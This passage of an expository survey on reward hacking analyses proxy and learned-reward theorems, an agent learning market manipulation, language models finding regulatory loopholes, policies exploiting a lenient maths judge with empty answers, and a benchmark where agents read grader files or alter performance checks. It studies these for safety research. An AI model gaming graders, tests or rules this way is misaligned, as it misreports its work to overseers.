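A hackable pair is also weaker evidence of a problem than a manipulable profile, where some voter can gain. It shows only that the proxy ranks two policies in the wrong order, which may not matter if the agent can do better than both. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and the proxy gives 3 for the attic and 1 for each of the other two rooms. The proxy wrongly ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the other two rooms, so the pair is hackable. But the robot maximises the proxy by cleaning all three rooms, which also maximises the true reward.

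Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot could earn a high true reward by solving climate change, but it is very unlikely to learn to do this while training to wash dishes, so a proxy that undervalues that outcome does little harm. They suggest weighting misordered policies by how likely the agent is to encounter them during training. For voting, mathematicians have proved lower bounds on the share of manipulable profiles under a uniform distribution. A comparable count for rewards would need assumptions about the path training takes.

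### Low error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study rewards a model has learned from data. They measure harm by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best policy, divided by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. A regret of 0 is optimal and 1 is the worst possible. This measure differs from both misreport gain and learning regret.

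Let $D$ be the distribution of states and actions in the training data. A learned reward $\hat R$ has average error at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\!\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\text{range of } R}\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

Fluri and colleagues call $D$ safe for an error $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$ if every policy that is optimal for a learned reward with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ has a regret below $L$. If any such policy has a regret of $L$ or more, they call this an error-regret mismatch.

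Their two main results sound contradictory until one looks at the order of the quantifiers:

- For every $D$ that gives each action some probability in every state, and every $L > 0$, there is an $\varepsilon > 0$ that makes $D$ safe.
- For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there are distributions $D$ that are unsafe. It is enough that some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and uses only states and actions with a total probability below $\varepsilon$ under $D$.

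The tolerable error therefore depends on the data, and no single error is small enough for all data. Lukas Fluri's own summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of } J_R}{\text{range of } R}\cdot\min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the range of $J_R$ is the gap in total reward between the best and worst policies. The minimum is the important term. An error that is harmless when the rarest action makes up 1% of the data may be far too large when it makes up a millionth.

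For a small example, take a chatbot that faces one dangerous request and can answer it in three ways.

| Answer | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer in plain English | 9.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer in an unusual style | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The learned reward is wrong about one answer in 1,000, and its average error is only 0.0011. But a chatbot that maximises this reward always gives the harmful answer in the unusual style, which has a regret of 1. The average error on the chatbot's answers is therefore 1.1. As in the earlier mechanism with a gain of 100, optimization has made a rare case more common, here by a factor of 1,000.

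An average error below 0.001 would rule this out, because the smallest average error that puts the unusual answer level with the refusal is 0.001, which comes from overrating the unusual answer by 1. The general condition is slightly stricter and gives a threshold of 0.0007 for $L = 1$. Such a small error is also difficult to verify, because a random test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of the unusual style.

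More data may not help if there are many ways to misbehave. With more than 100 harmful styles, at least one makes up less than 1% of any dataset, so a reward model can overrate that style by the full range of the reward and still have an average error below 0.01. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe if at least $1/\varepsilon$ policies have a regret of $L$ or more and no two of them take the same action in the same state.

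These results cover the worst case over learned reward functions, so they don't establish how likely training is to produce a bad one. Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. A reward model that has learned to penalise harmful answers in English may well penalise them in other styles too. But the agent needs only one overrated style to exploit. If each of 1,000 unusual styles had an independent 1% chance of being overrated, at least one would almost certainly be overrated. The theorems also assume that the agent finds the exact maximum of the learned reward. A real agent that never tries the overrated answer during training gets no feedback that would lead it there.

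### What regularisation changes

Developers of language models usually penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. Fluri and colleagues show that, even with this penalty, how small the error must be to guarantee low regret still depends on the data. If the data cover every action and the reference policy does not already maximise the true reward minus the penalty, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, the agent can still have a regret of $L$ or more if the data contain too few examples of the worst behaviour.

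The chatbot shows why. Use the training shares as the reference policy, and penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it with a weight of $\beta$. The best policy then gives each answer with probability proportional to

$$\text{reference share} \times e^{\hat R/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a learned reward of 1.1 raises the share of the unusual answer only from 0.1% to 0.3%, so the penalty makes this mistake nearly harmless. The chatbot gives that answer half the time only when the learned reward reaches about 1.7, and the average error is then 0.0017. If the answer made up only a millionth of the data, the required reward would rise to about 2.4, but the average error would fall to 0.0000024. The required mistake grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, while its weight in the average shrinks in direct proportion.

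Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this result for the usual method of training language models on human preferences, where the error concerns predicted choices between two answers instead of reward values. The method is unsafe in their sense if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability. They expect real language models to meet this condition, because a model spreads very little probability over the vast majority of possible answers.

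### Correlated proxies and a penalty on visit counts

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy reward using a weaker condition than unhackability. The proxy's correlation $\rho$ with the true reward only has to be positive over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and the two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so a mediocre policy that still beats the base policy doesn't count.

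One example is a traffic simulator where a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true reward depends on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. An agent that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Their remedy follows from their earlier bound on the true improvement. The agent maximises

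$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\text{base})},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and the chi-squared divergence compares normalised visit counts. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

Penalising visit counts matters because small changes in action can add up. Suppose a policy matches the base policy except for a 1% chance, at each step, of entering a state it can't leave. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but after 100 steps it has a 63% chance of being stuck. In a simulator of diabetes patients, Laidlaw and colleagues found that an agent giving slightly less insulin than the base policy moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that no penalty from a broad family based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

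The penalties were tested in several simulators. The pandemic agent sets lockdown rules under a proxy that leaves out political costs, and the insulin agent's proxy prioritizes saving money. In the tomato world, a robot can stand in a sprinkler, from which all the plants look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visit counts | Trained on the true reward |
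|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy every time. With the penalty on visit counts, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced in traffic and insulin, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. In the tomato world it did better than an agent trained on the true reward, so that training had not found the best policy there. All the penalised results use the best of several penalty strengths for each method. A designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that the penalty on visit counts worked over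 a wider range of strengths.

The method's guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where one of these policies improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, so the method can't guarantee that the penalised agent will improve. The bound would still prevent hacking in those cases, since the agent could stay with the base policy.

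Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Let $P$ be the improvement in the proxy, in standard deviations. They prove that

$$\text{true improvement} \ge \rho P - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and $P = 0.8$, this guarantees an improvement of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 from the earlier bound. Both bounds become positive when $P$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so they guarantee improvement over the base policy for the same policies. Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw's in five environments, though it maximises that same measure. Their guarantee has the same gap, because the correlation does not constrain rewards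 for states and actions the base policy never visits, and the worst reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

### Does finite evaluation make hacking inevitable?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* argues that neither better data nor better penalties can remove reward hacking. Its proof assumes that the quality of a task has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the task has, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that the agent's effort is limited. The paper concludes that any optimised agent neglects the qualities that the evaluation leaves out.

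These premises are plausible, but they don't imply the conclusion by themselves. Suppose quality has ten dimensions and the evaluation reports one number, the designer's own weighted total of all ten. The evaluation reports fewer dimensions than quality has, yet an agent that maximises this number does exactly what the designer wants. The paper's reply to a similar objection is that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. Controlling only one direction does no harm if that direction matches the designer's weighting, as it does here.

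The conclusion comes from a further assumption about how the agent divides its effort. If the designer gives quality $i$ a weight of $w_i$ and the evaluation gives it $r_i$, the agent acts as if its weight were

$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if the evaluation covers it, and } \ (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if not.}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the agent. Qualities outside the evaluation now get the smallest weight relative to their true value, so the agent neglects them by construction. This is a reasonable model of an evaluation that ignores some qualities entirely, but the designer has to show that her evaluation does this.

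The theorem also gives no minimum size for the loss. Suppose two qualities are equally important, the evaluation covers only one of them, all weights $w_i$ and $r_i$ are 1, and quality grows with the square root of effort. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the covered quality instead of the ideal 50%, and total quality is 5% below the best possible. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.14%. The paper compares the agent with the ideal division of effort, while Laidlaw and colleagues compare it with a base policy. An agent could therefore be distorted in the paper's sense and still improve on the base policy.

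A fifth premise is that each tool an agent has adds a quality to check, as do many pairs of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluation that checks five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The paper proves that coverage approaches zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

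Its next claim, that hacking grows more severe without bound, does not follow. In the square-root example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss falls from 5% to 0.5% when the evaluation covers one quality out of 100 instead of one out of two. This is because the 99 neglected qualities all have the same reduced weight and compete mostly with each other. Whether more tools make hacking worse is therefore an empirical question. It could be tested, as the paper suggests, by giving the same model tool sets of different sizes and measuring the qualities that the evaluation omits.

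## Reinforcement learning agents that find loopholes

The theorems on learned rewards assume an agent that finds the exact maximum of its reward, but a real agent has to come across an error in the reward during training and then learn to exploit it repeatedly. Three experiments published in 2026 examine this process in a simulated stock market, in simulated regulations, and in training against an automated judge of maths answers. A fourth study measures how often already trained language-model agents exploit weaknesses in their tests.

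### A trading agent that moves the price

Buying shares usually pushes their price up, and a large order moves the price less per share than a small one. A trader can therefore buy in many small pieces, then sell everything at once at the higher price, making a profit and keeping no shares. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested whether a reinforcement learning agent could learn this strategy in a simulated market with 21 time steps. The agent had to start and finish with no shares, so it could not profit simply by owning a share that rose in value.

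In their market, a trade of size $v$ moves the price permanently by $\theta v^{0.1}$, upward for a purchase and downward for a sale. It also worsens the trader's own price by $\kappa v$ for that trade only. The settings are $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\kappa = 0.0003$, and random noise moves the price at every step. Suppose a trader buys an amount $\alpha$ in each of the first 20 steps and sells the whole $20\alpha$ in the last one. His average profit is

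$$210\,\theta\,\alpha^{1.1} - 420\,\kappa\,\alpha^2.$$

The first term is what he gains by pushing up the price before he sells, and the second is the cost of trading quickly. The best $\alpha$ is about 0.07, which earns about 0.0005. Twenty purchases of this size raise the price about 15 times as much as one sale of the same total size lowers it. If a trade's effect were proportional to its size, every round trip would lose money on average at these settings.

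The agent wasn't given the price formula. It observed only the time, its holdings and the current price, and it trained for 500 episodes. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a method that was given the form of the formula, estimated the parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, and then computed the best trades under those estimates. As a benchmark, they used the true parameters to compute the best plan with one buying speed and one selling speed. The table shows the average profit, in ten-thousandths, over 1,000 new simulations.

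| Volatility | Agent, 500 episodes | Estimated formula, 500 orders | Estimated formula, 5,000 orders | Two-speed plan, true formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.003 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 32 |

The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell at the end, earning a profit of 5, the most the formula allows for this pattern. At the intermediate volatility of 0.003, this profit was statistically significant ($p = 0.01$). Tsaknaki and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that two of the other methods were also significantly profitable at this volatility. The two-speed plan has $p = 0.07$, and the method with 5,000 orders reached significance in only 5% of repetitions, about the rate expected by chance.

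The estimated formula did badly with little data because the optimizer acted on errors in the estimates. For instance, if the estimate of $\kappa$ is too low, heavy trading looks cheap, so the method trades heavily and loses money.

At the highest volatility, no method made a significant profit. The opportunity still exists, because a given plan's average profit doesn't depend on volatility, but noise hides it. The agent's profit varied by 0.0434 from run to run. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting an average of 0.0005 against that much noise takes about 7,500 runs, but the test had only 1,000. The lack of a significant profit therefore doesn't show that the market is safe from a trader with more data.

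The highest volatility is the most realistic. Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's share price in April 2018 and chose price effects proportional to those of real orders. The agent made its significant profits in markets where volatility was five to nine times lower.

The form of the reward further weakens the evidence that a search for profit alone leads to manipulation. In the published formula, the reward at each step is $S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$, where $S_t$ is the price and $v_t$ is positive for a purchase. This rewards the agent for buying, although buying costs money. That explains why the agent bought first, and it then had to sell because the rules required it to end with no holdings. When the sign of the first term was reversed, which is closer to the true cash flow, the agent learned to sell first and buy back at the end. Both patterns have the same average profit in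 this model, but Tsaknaki and colleagues report earnings only for the agent that bought first.

Even so, the example shows how an agent can influence a market. Its purchases drive up the price at which it later sells, so a regulator who studied only prices recorded without the agent would not see the opportunity.

### Regulations with their amendments removed

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems for studying loopholes in written rules. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed later amendments that had closed known loopholes. They planted loopholes in another 20, and the last 20 retell those planted cases in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

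In one historical case, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply and loses points if the airline penalises him. A language model reads the rules and the scoring system, and training repeats the following steps:

1. The model writes six plans.
2. A second language model, the simulator, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, applies hidden rules about their consequences, and calculates a score.
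3. Plans that break a rule earn no reward. The others earn more the higher they rank among the six, with a bonus for beating the best earlier score.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write plans like those with above-average rewards.
5. The second model writes a patch, a new rule that closes each loophole the plans exploited, and adds it to the rules for the next round.

Ten rounds produced 60 plans per rule system. Liu and colleagues counted how many of the removed amendments, or the patches for planted loopholes, would have closed a loophole in one of the plans. They gave three other methods the same budget of 60 plans. The table shows the percentage of loopholes that each method recovered.

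| Method | Historical | Planted | Planted, in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans in one pass, no feedback | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with patches, no training | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search that combines and alters the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

On the historical cases, reinforcement learning recovered 7.5 percentage points more of the loopholes than one-pass sampling. But sampling alone recovered more than half, so the untrained model could write most of these loopholes into its plans. Reinforcement learning did no better than evolutionary search on the planted cases, and it did worse than one-pass sampling in the invented worlds.

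Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the cases. A planted case centres on one loophole, so little is left to find afterwards, while a real regulation may have several. News reports, forums and policy documents describe the historical loopholes, so another possible explanation is that the model had read about them before the experiment. Reinforcement learning might then have helped it recall known loopholes instead of discovering new ones.

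The invented worlds can't settle whether memory explains the advantage, because they are retellings of the planted cases, not the historical ones. A more direct test would move the 32 real regulations into invented worlds and check whether the advantage survived. A model trained only on the historical cases recovered over 15 points more on both planted sets than models trained on those sets directly, which counts against memory as the whole explanation. The model had apparently learned something general about searching rules, although this comparison uses the best of several saved versions of it.

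Liu and colleagues also point to a case about drug patents. The patches in that run first matched a restriction Congress enacted in 2003, then one that followed from a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and finally some that lawmakers had proposed but not enacted. The search may have run ahead of the regulators, but memory could also explain the sequence, because the proposals were public too.

### Why patching did not settle

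Liu and colleagues continued the loop for 100 rounds on five of the historical cases. In three of them, the best score came by round 12. Yet the model kept producing new loopholes, reaching a total of between 12 and 65 per case, and the rules grew by up to 58 patches.

Many patches addressed the visible wording of an exploit but left its mechanism in place. The same outcome still earned reward, so training favoured plans that satisfied the new wording and reached that outcome another way. Later plans often used the old mechanism but described it in more compliant-sounding language. When the researchers multiplied all penalties by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of them.

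The patches had some effect. In the final round, only one of six plans complied with all the rules in the airline case, and none did in the other four cases. Six plans are too few to show whether loopholes were running out. The search continued through 100 rounds of patching, but the experiment doesn't show that it would never end.

The measurements depend heavily on one language model, which acted as the simulator, wrote the patches, and judged whether a plan matched an amendment. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of these judgements against human labels, and 93 agreed. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 83, so the task is partly a matter of opinion. The measure also favours broad plans. One airline plan combined so many tactics that it alone matched nine of the ten amendments. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence for a mechanism and don't claim to measure real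 economic damage.

### Which loophole a learner exploits first

Neither experiment explains why an agent learns one exploit before another. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by training a small language model on maths problems. A second language model compared each answer with a reference solution and accepted or rejected it. Judges of this kind sometimes accept empty answers, such as a single punctuation mark or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

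The training method, called GRPO, has the policy answer each problem eight times. It then makes answers more likely if their reward is above the average for their group of eight. With 32 problems per step, the policy produces 256 answers. For each of 14 patterns of empty answer, Lyu and colleagues measured two quantities before training: how often the starting policy produces it, and how often the judge accepts it. Their product gives the exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples per step:

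$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{share of answers with the pattern} \times \text{judge's acceptance rate}.$$

In one run, the first of two patterns made up 2.46% of the policy's answers, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time. The second made up 0.66%, and the judge accepted it 86% of the time. Their exposures were about 4.3 and 1.5. The policy exploited the first pattern at step 40, even though the judge wrongly accepted the second at a higher rate.

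These shares are artificially high. The original policy almost never produced any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that contained them. In the main runs, about a quarter of these examples were empty answers. Lyu and colleagues varied how often each pattern appeared, which let them separate the effect of the policy's habits from that of the judge's mistakes.

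A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first exploit in 6 of these runs, and the policy's initial habits alone in 2. The 12 runs started from only three different fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. In six further runs with new starting policies and only two patterns each, exposure again predicted the first exploit every time.

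A judge's average accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would learn to exploit it. On ordinary answers, one judge was 97.9% accurate and another 93.3%, averaged over right and wrong answers. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted certain empty answers far more often than the other did, but these were so rare among ordinary answers that they barely affected its average.

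All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO gives an accepted answer a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}},$$

where $q$ is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If the only accepted answer in a group is an exploit, its weight is 2.47. If the judge also accepts six honest answers, the weight falls to 0.35. An exploit therefore teaches the policy much more when honest attempts fail. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

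Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once most answers in a group use it, the group's average reward rises, and another pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it even more often. In the run with two patterns, the second began to spread quickly ten steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300.

Blocking an exploit also led the policy to find another, much as the patches did in SocioHack. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

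### How long a rare exploit takes to learn

In the main runs, each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before exploitation began. The number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with twice the exposure was exploited after about half as many steps. This is what we would expect if exploitation begins after a fairly stable number of rewards.

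Without the added examples, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy contained any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted every one, the total exposure would be below 0.03 per step. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in 300-step training runs without the added examples.

At an exposure of 0.03, the policy would get one rewarded exploit every 33 steps on average. By the formula for repeated tries, it would have a probability of about 99.99% of getting at least one within 300 steps, but the expected number is only nine. If the rate stayed at 0.03, collecting 234 would take an average of 7,800 steps, and collecting 804 would take 26,800. So even when a search is almost certain to hit an exploit once, the learner may not adopt it soon.

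Reinforcement could shorten the wait, because each reward makes the pattern more common. In the experiments, the first patterns that the policy exploited collected rewards at up to 3.4 times their initial exposure. At that rate, 234 rewards would take about 2,300 steps. Larger training batches would also shorten the wait if the required number of rewards stayed the same, since exposure grows with the number of answers per step.

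Other effects could further delay exploitation or prevent it. Real judges reject many empty answers, so the true exposure is lower than 0.03. The policy may also drop a rare pattern as it learns from its other answers, or improve at maths until exploits offer little advantage. No pattern in the main runs took off with an exposure below 1.92, so applying the relationship at 0.03 means extrapolating by a factor of more than 60. The evidence also comes from a single small policy and 14 known patterns. A larger model might produce exploits that the audit did not include.

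### Exploit rates of finished agents

Developers train commercial models at a far larger scale, but outsiders can usually test only the finished models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks such as cleaning data, analysing logs and speeding up a program. Each model could run commands and edit files. Every task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, such as reading files meant for the grader, inventing intermediate results, or changing the code that measures performance. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. A program searched the logs for exploits, whether or not the final answer was correct.

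The table shows the percentage of each model's attempts that contained an exploit, for nine of the models. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and stricter checks, but allowed the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
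| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero provide the most informative comparison because they share an architecture and initial training. The developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited the tasks over 20 times as often as V3. This fits the view that reinforcement learning teaches models to find exploits, but all of the two models' later training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

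Thaman found that the exploit rate rose or stayed level for all 13 models on the harder versions, where a successful honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. These models had already been trained, and may be more likely to take a shortcut when the honest solution is long. Lyu and colleagues also saw more exploitation on hard problems, but in their study difficulty changed what the policy learned during training. In both cases, a low exploit rate on easy tasks is weak evidence about the rate on hard ones.

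A measured rate of zero also doesn't rule out rare exploits. Thaman's 95% confidence interval for the two models at 0% extends to 1.3%, which would mean up to 130 exploits in 10,000 tasks. The detection program may also have missed some exploits, so Thaman treats the rates as lower bounds. Small differences between models mean little. Some published rates for single task types are as low as 0.4%, which is smaller than the stated sample sizes appear to allow. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, so these figures don't describe the agents of late 2026.

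Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by moving the grader out of reach, restricting file access, checking intermediate steps and randomising some outputs. Together these changes reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed. However, the tested models had not trained in the new environment. If developers used it for further training, a model could still earn rewards from the remaining exploits and learn to use them more often.

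## Guarantees that hold against search

Thaman's stricter environment left an exploit rate of 0.8%, and further training could raise it again. An everywhere bound rules this out for a single use of a mechanism. If $g_i(v) \le \varepsilon$ at every profile, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim Q}[g_i(v)] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every distribution } Q,$$

because an average can't exceed the largest value. In the mechanism with a gain of 0.1 at every profile, an agent that searches perfectly and picks its own profiles still gains only 0.1.

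### Gains that add up

The cap applies to one report in one round, so gains of 0.1 add up to 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. This weakens Schummer's argument that people ignore small gains. If finding the right misreport costs 50, nobody would look for it to gain 0.1 once, but software that can reuse the misreport recovers the cost after 500 rounds.

Adding up the caps also assumes that today's report doesn't affect tomorrow's rule, which is false when a seller sets reserves from past bids.

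Extra identities cause a similar problem. Placing a fire station at the median reported spot is DSIC when each resident reports once. Suppose one of 101 residents lives at the far end of the street and registers 50 extra accounts that all report her spot. The median moves from the 51st resident along the street to the 76th. Together the extra reports move the station a long way towards her, even though she could not gain by changing any one report.

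### Differential privacy as a bound on manipulation

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the output of a randomised procedure. Computer scientists developed it to protect people whose records appear in a dataset. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that it also limits what people can gain by lying. A mechanism $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two profiles of reports $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one person's report, and for every set of outcomes $S$,

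$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(x') \in S].$$

If no outcome becomes more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, no non-negative utility can grow by more than that factor on average. Let $U$ be a participant's expected utility from telling the truth. A lie gives at most $e^{\varepsilon}U$, so with utilities between 0 and 1 the gain is at most

$$(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\,U \le e^{\varepsilon} - 1.$$

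For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.01005. The bound holds at every profile, whatever the others report, so the designer needs no test distribution.

The bound also covers groups. Avigad (2008), in slides also titled *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, gives the factor as $e^{k\varepsilon}$ when $k$ reports change. Fifty coordinated identities with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ can therefore change probabilities by a factor of $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, and their controller's gain is at most 0.65. A tighter limit on the gain is $1 - e^{-k\varepsilon}$, because the lie can't be worth more than 1 and the truth is worth at least $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times as much as the lie. The same slides show that the values of $\varepsilon$ add up when a designer applies several private mechanisms in sequence.

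| Coordinated reports ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) | Probability factor | Bound $e^{k\varepsilon} - 1$ | Bound $1 - e^{-k\varepsilon}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 0.649 | 0.393 |
| 500 | 148 | 147 | 0.993 |

With 500 identities, the guarantee almost disappears. These figures apply when one person controls all the identities and has a total utility between 0 and 1. In a coalition of 50 people, each member could gain up to 0.39.

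Whether the guarantee covers newly created accounts depends on the definition. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) distinguishes a version that compares datasets with one record replaced from a version that compares datasets with one record added or removed. Only the second version directly limits the effect of extra accounts. Under that version, a participant who changes her own report and adds 49 others makes 51 changes, because replacing a report counts as one removal and one addition.

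The bound also scales with the difference between the best and worst outcomes. If that difference is a million dollars, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows a gain of about 10,000 dollars.

### What privacy costs the seller

Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, works through McSherry and Talwar's main example. A seller has unlimited copies of a program, and each of $n$ bidders values one copy at between 0 and 1. If she charges everyone a price $p$, her revenue $R(p)$ is $p$ times the number of bids that are at least $p$. Picking the price with the highest revenue would let a single bidder change the price sharply when two prices are almost tied. She instead draws the price at random from $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$, with

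$$\Pr[p] \propto e^{\varepsilon R(p)/2}.$$

One bid changes $R(p)$ by at most 1, so it changes each price's weight by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, and the sum of the weights by at most the same factor. Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Roth's analysis implies that, with a probability of at least 99%, the seller's loss compared with the best single price is at most

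$$1 + \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\,(\ln n + \ln 100).$$

Suppose $n$ bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, so the best price of 1/2 earns about $n/4$. With a million bidders and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the seller loses at most 3,685 out of 250,000, or 1.5%. With 10,000 bidders, the limit on the loss is 2,764, which is more than the best possible revenue of 2,500, so it guarantees nothing. To keep a bidder's gain from using 50 identities at about 0.01, the seller needs $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, and with a million bidders she might then lose 74% of the revenue.

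Roth calls the loss, of order $(\ln n)/\varepsilon$, an exponential improvement on the order $\sqrt{n}$ loss of the best exactly truthful auction then known. That is true for a fixed $\varepsilon$, but at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the formula's loss falls below $\sqrt{n}$ only once there are around 18 million bidders, ignoring the constant in the other auction's bound. Roth also suggests setting $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{n}$, so that the gain from lying vanishes as the market grows. The loss is then of order $\sqrt{n}\ln n$, slightly worse than that of the exactly truthful auction.

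### If no report matters, why tell the truth?

Differential privacy ensures that participants gain almost nothing by lying, but a well-known objection is that they also lose almost nothing, since every report, true or false, is nearly optimal. *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (2025) makes a stronger version of this objection, arguing that the results barely depend on anyone's information, so participants have no incentive to report it truthfully.

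Roth replies that only part of the outcome has to be private. In the software auction, the random draw keeps any one bid from having much effect on the price, but each bidder's own bid decides whether he buys. If the price is 0.5, a bidder who values the software at 0.8 but reports 0.3 doesn't get to buy it and misses a surplus of 0.3.

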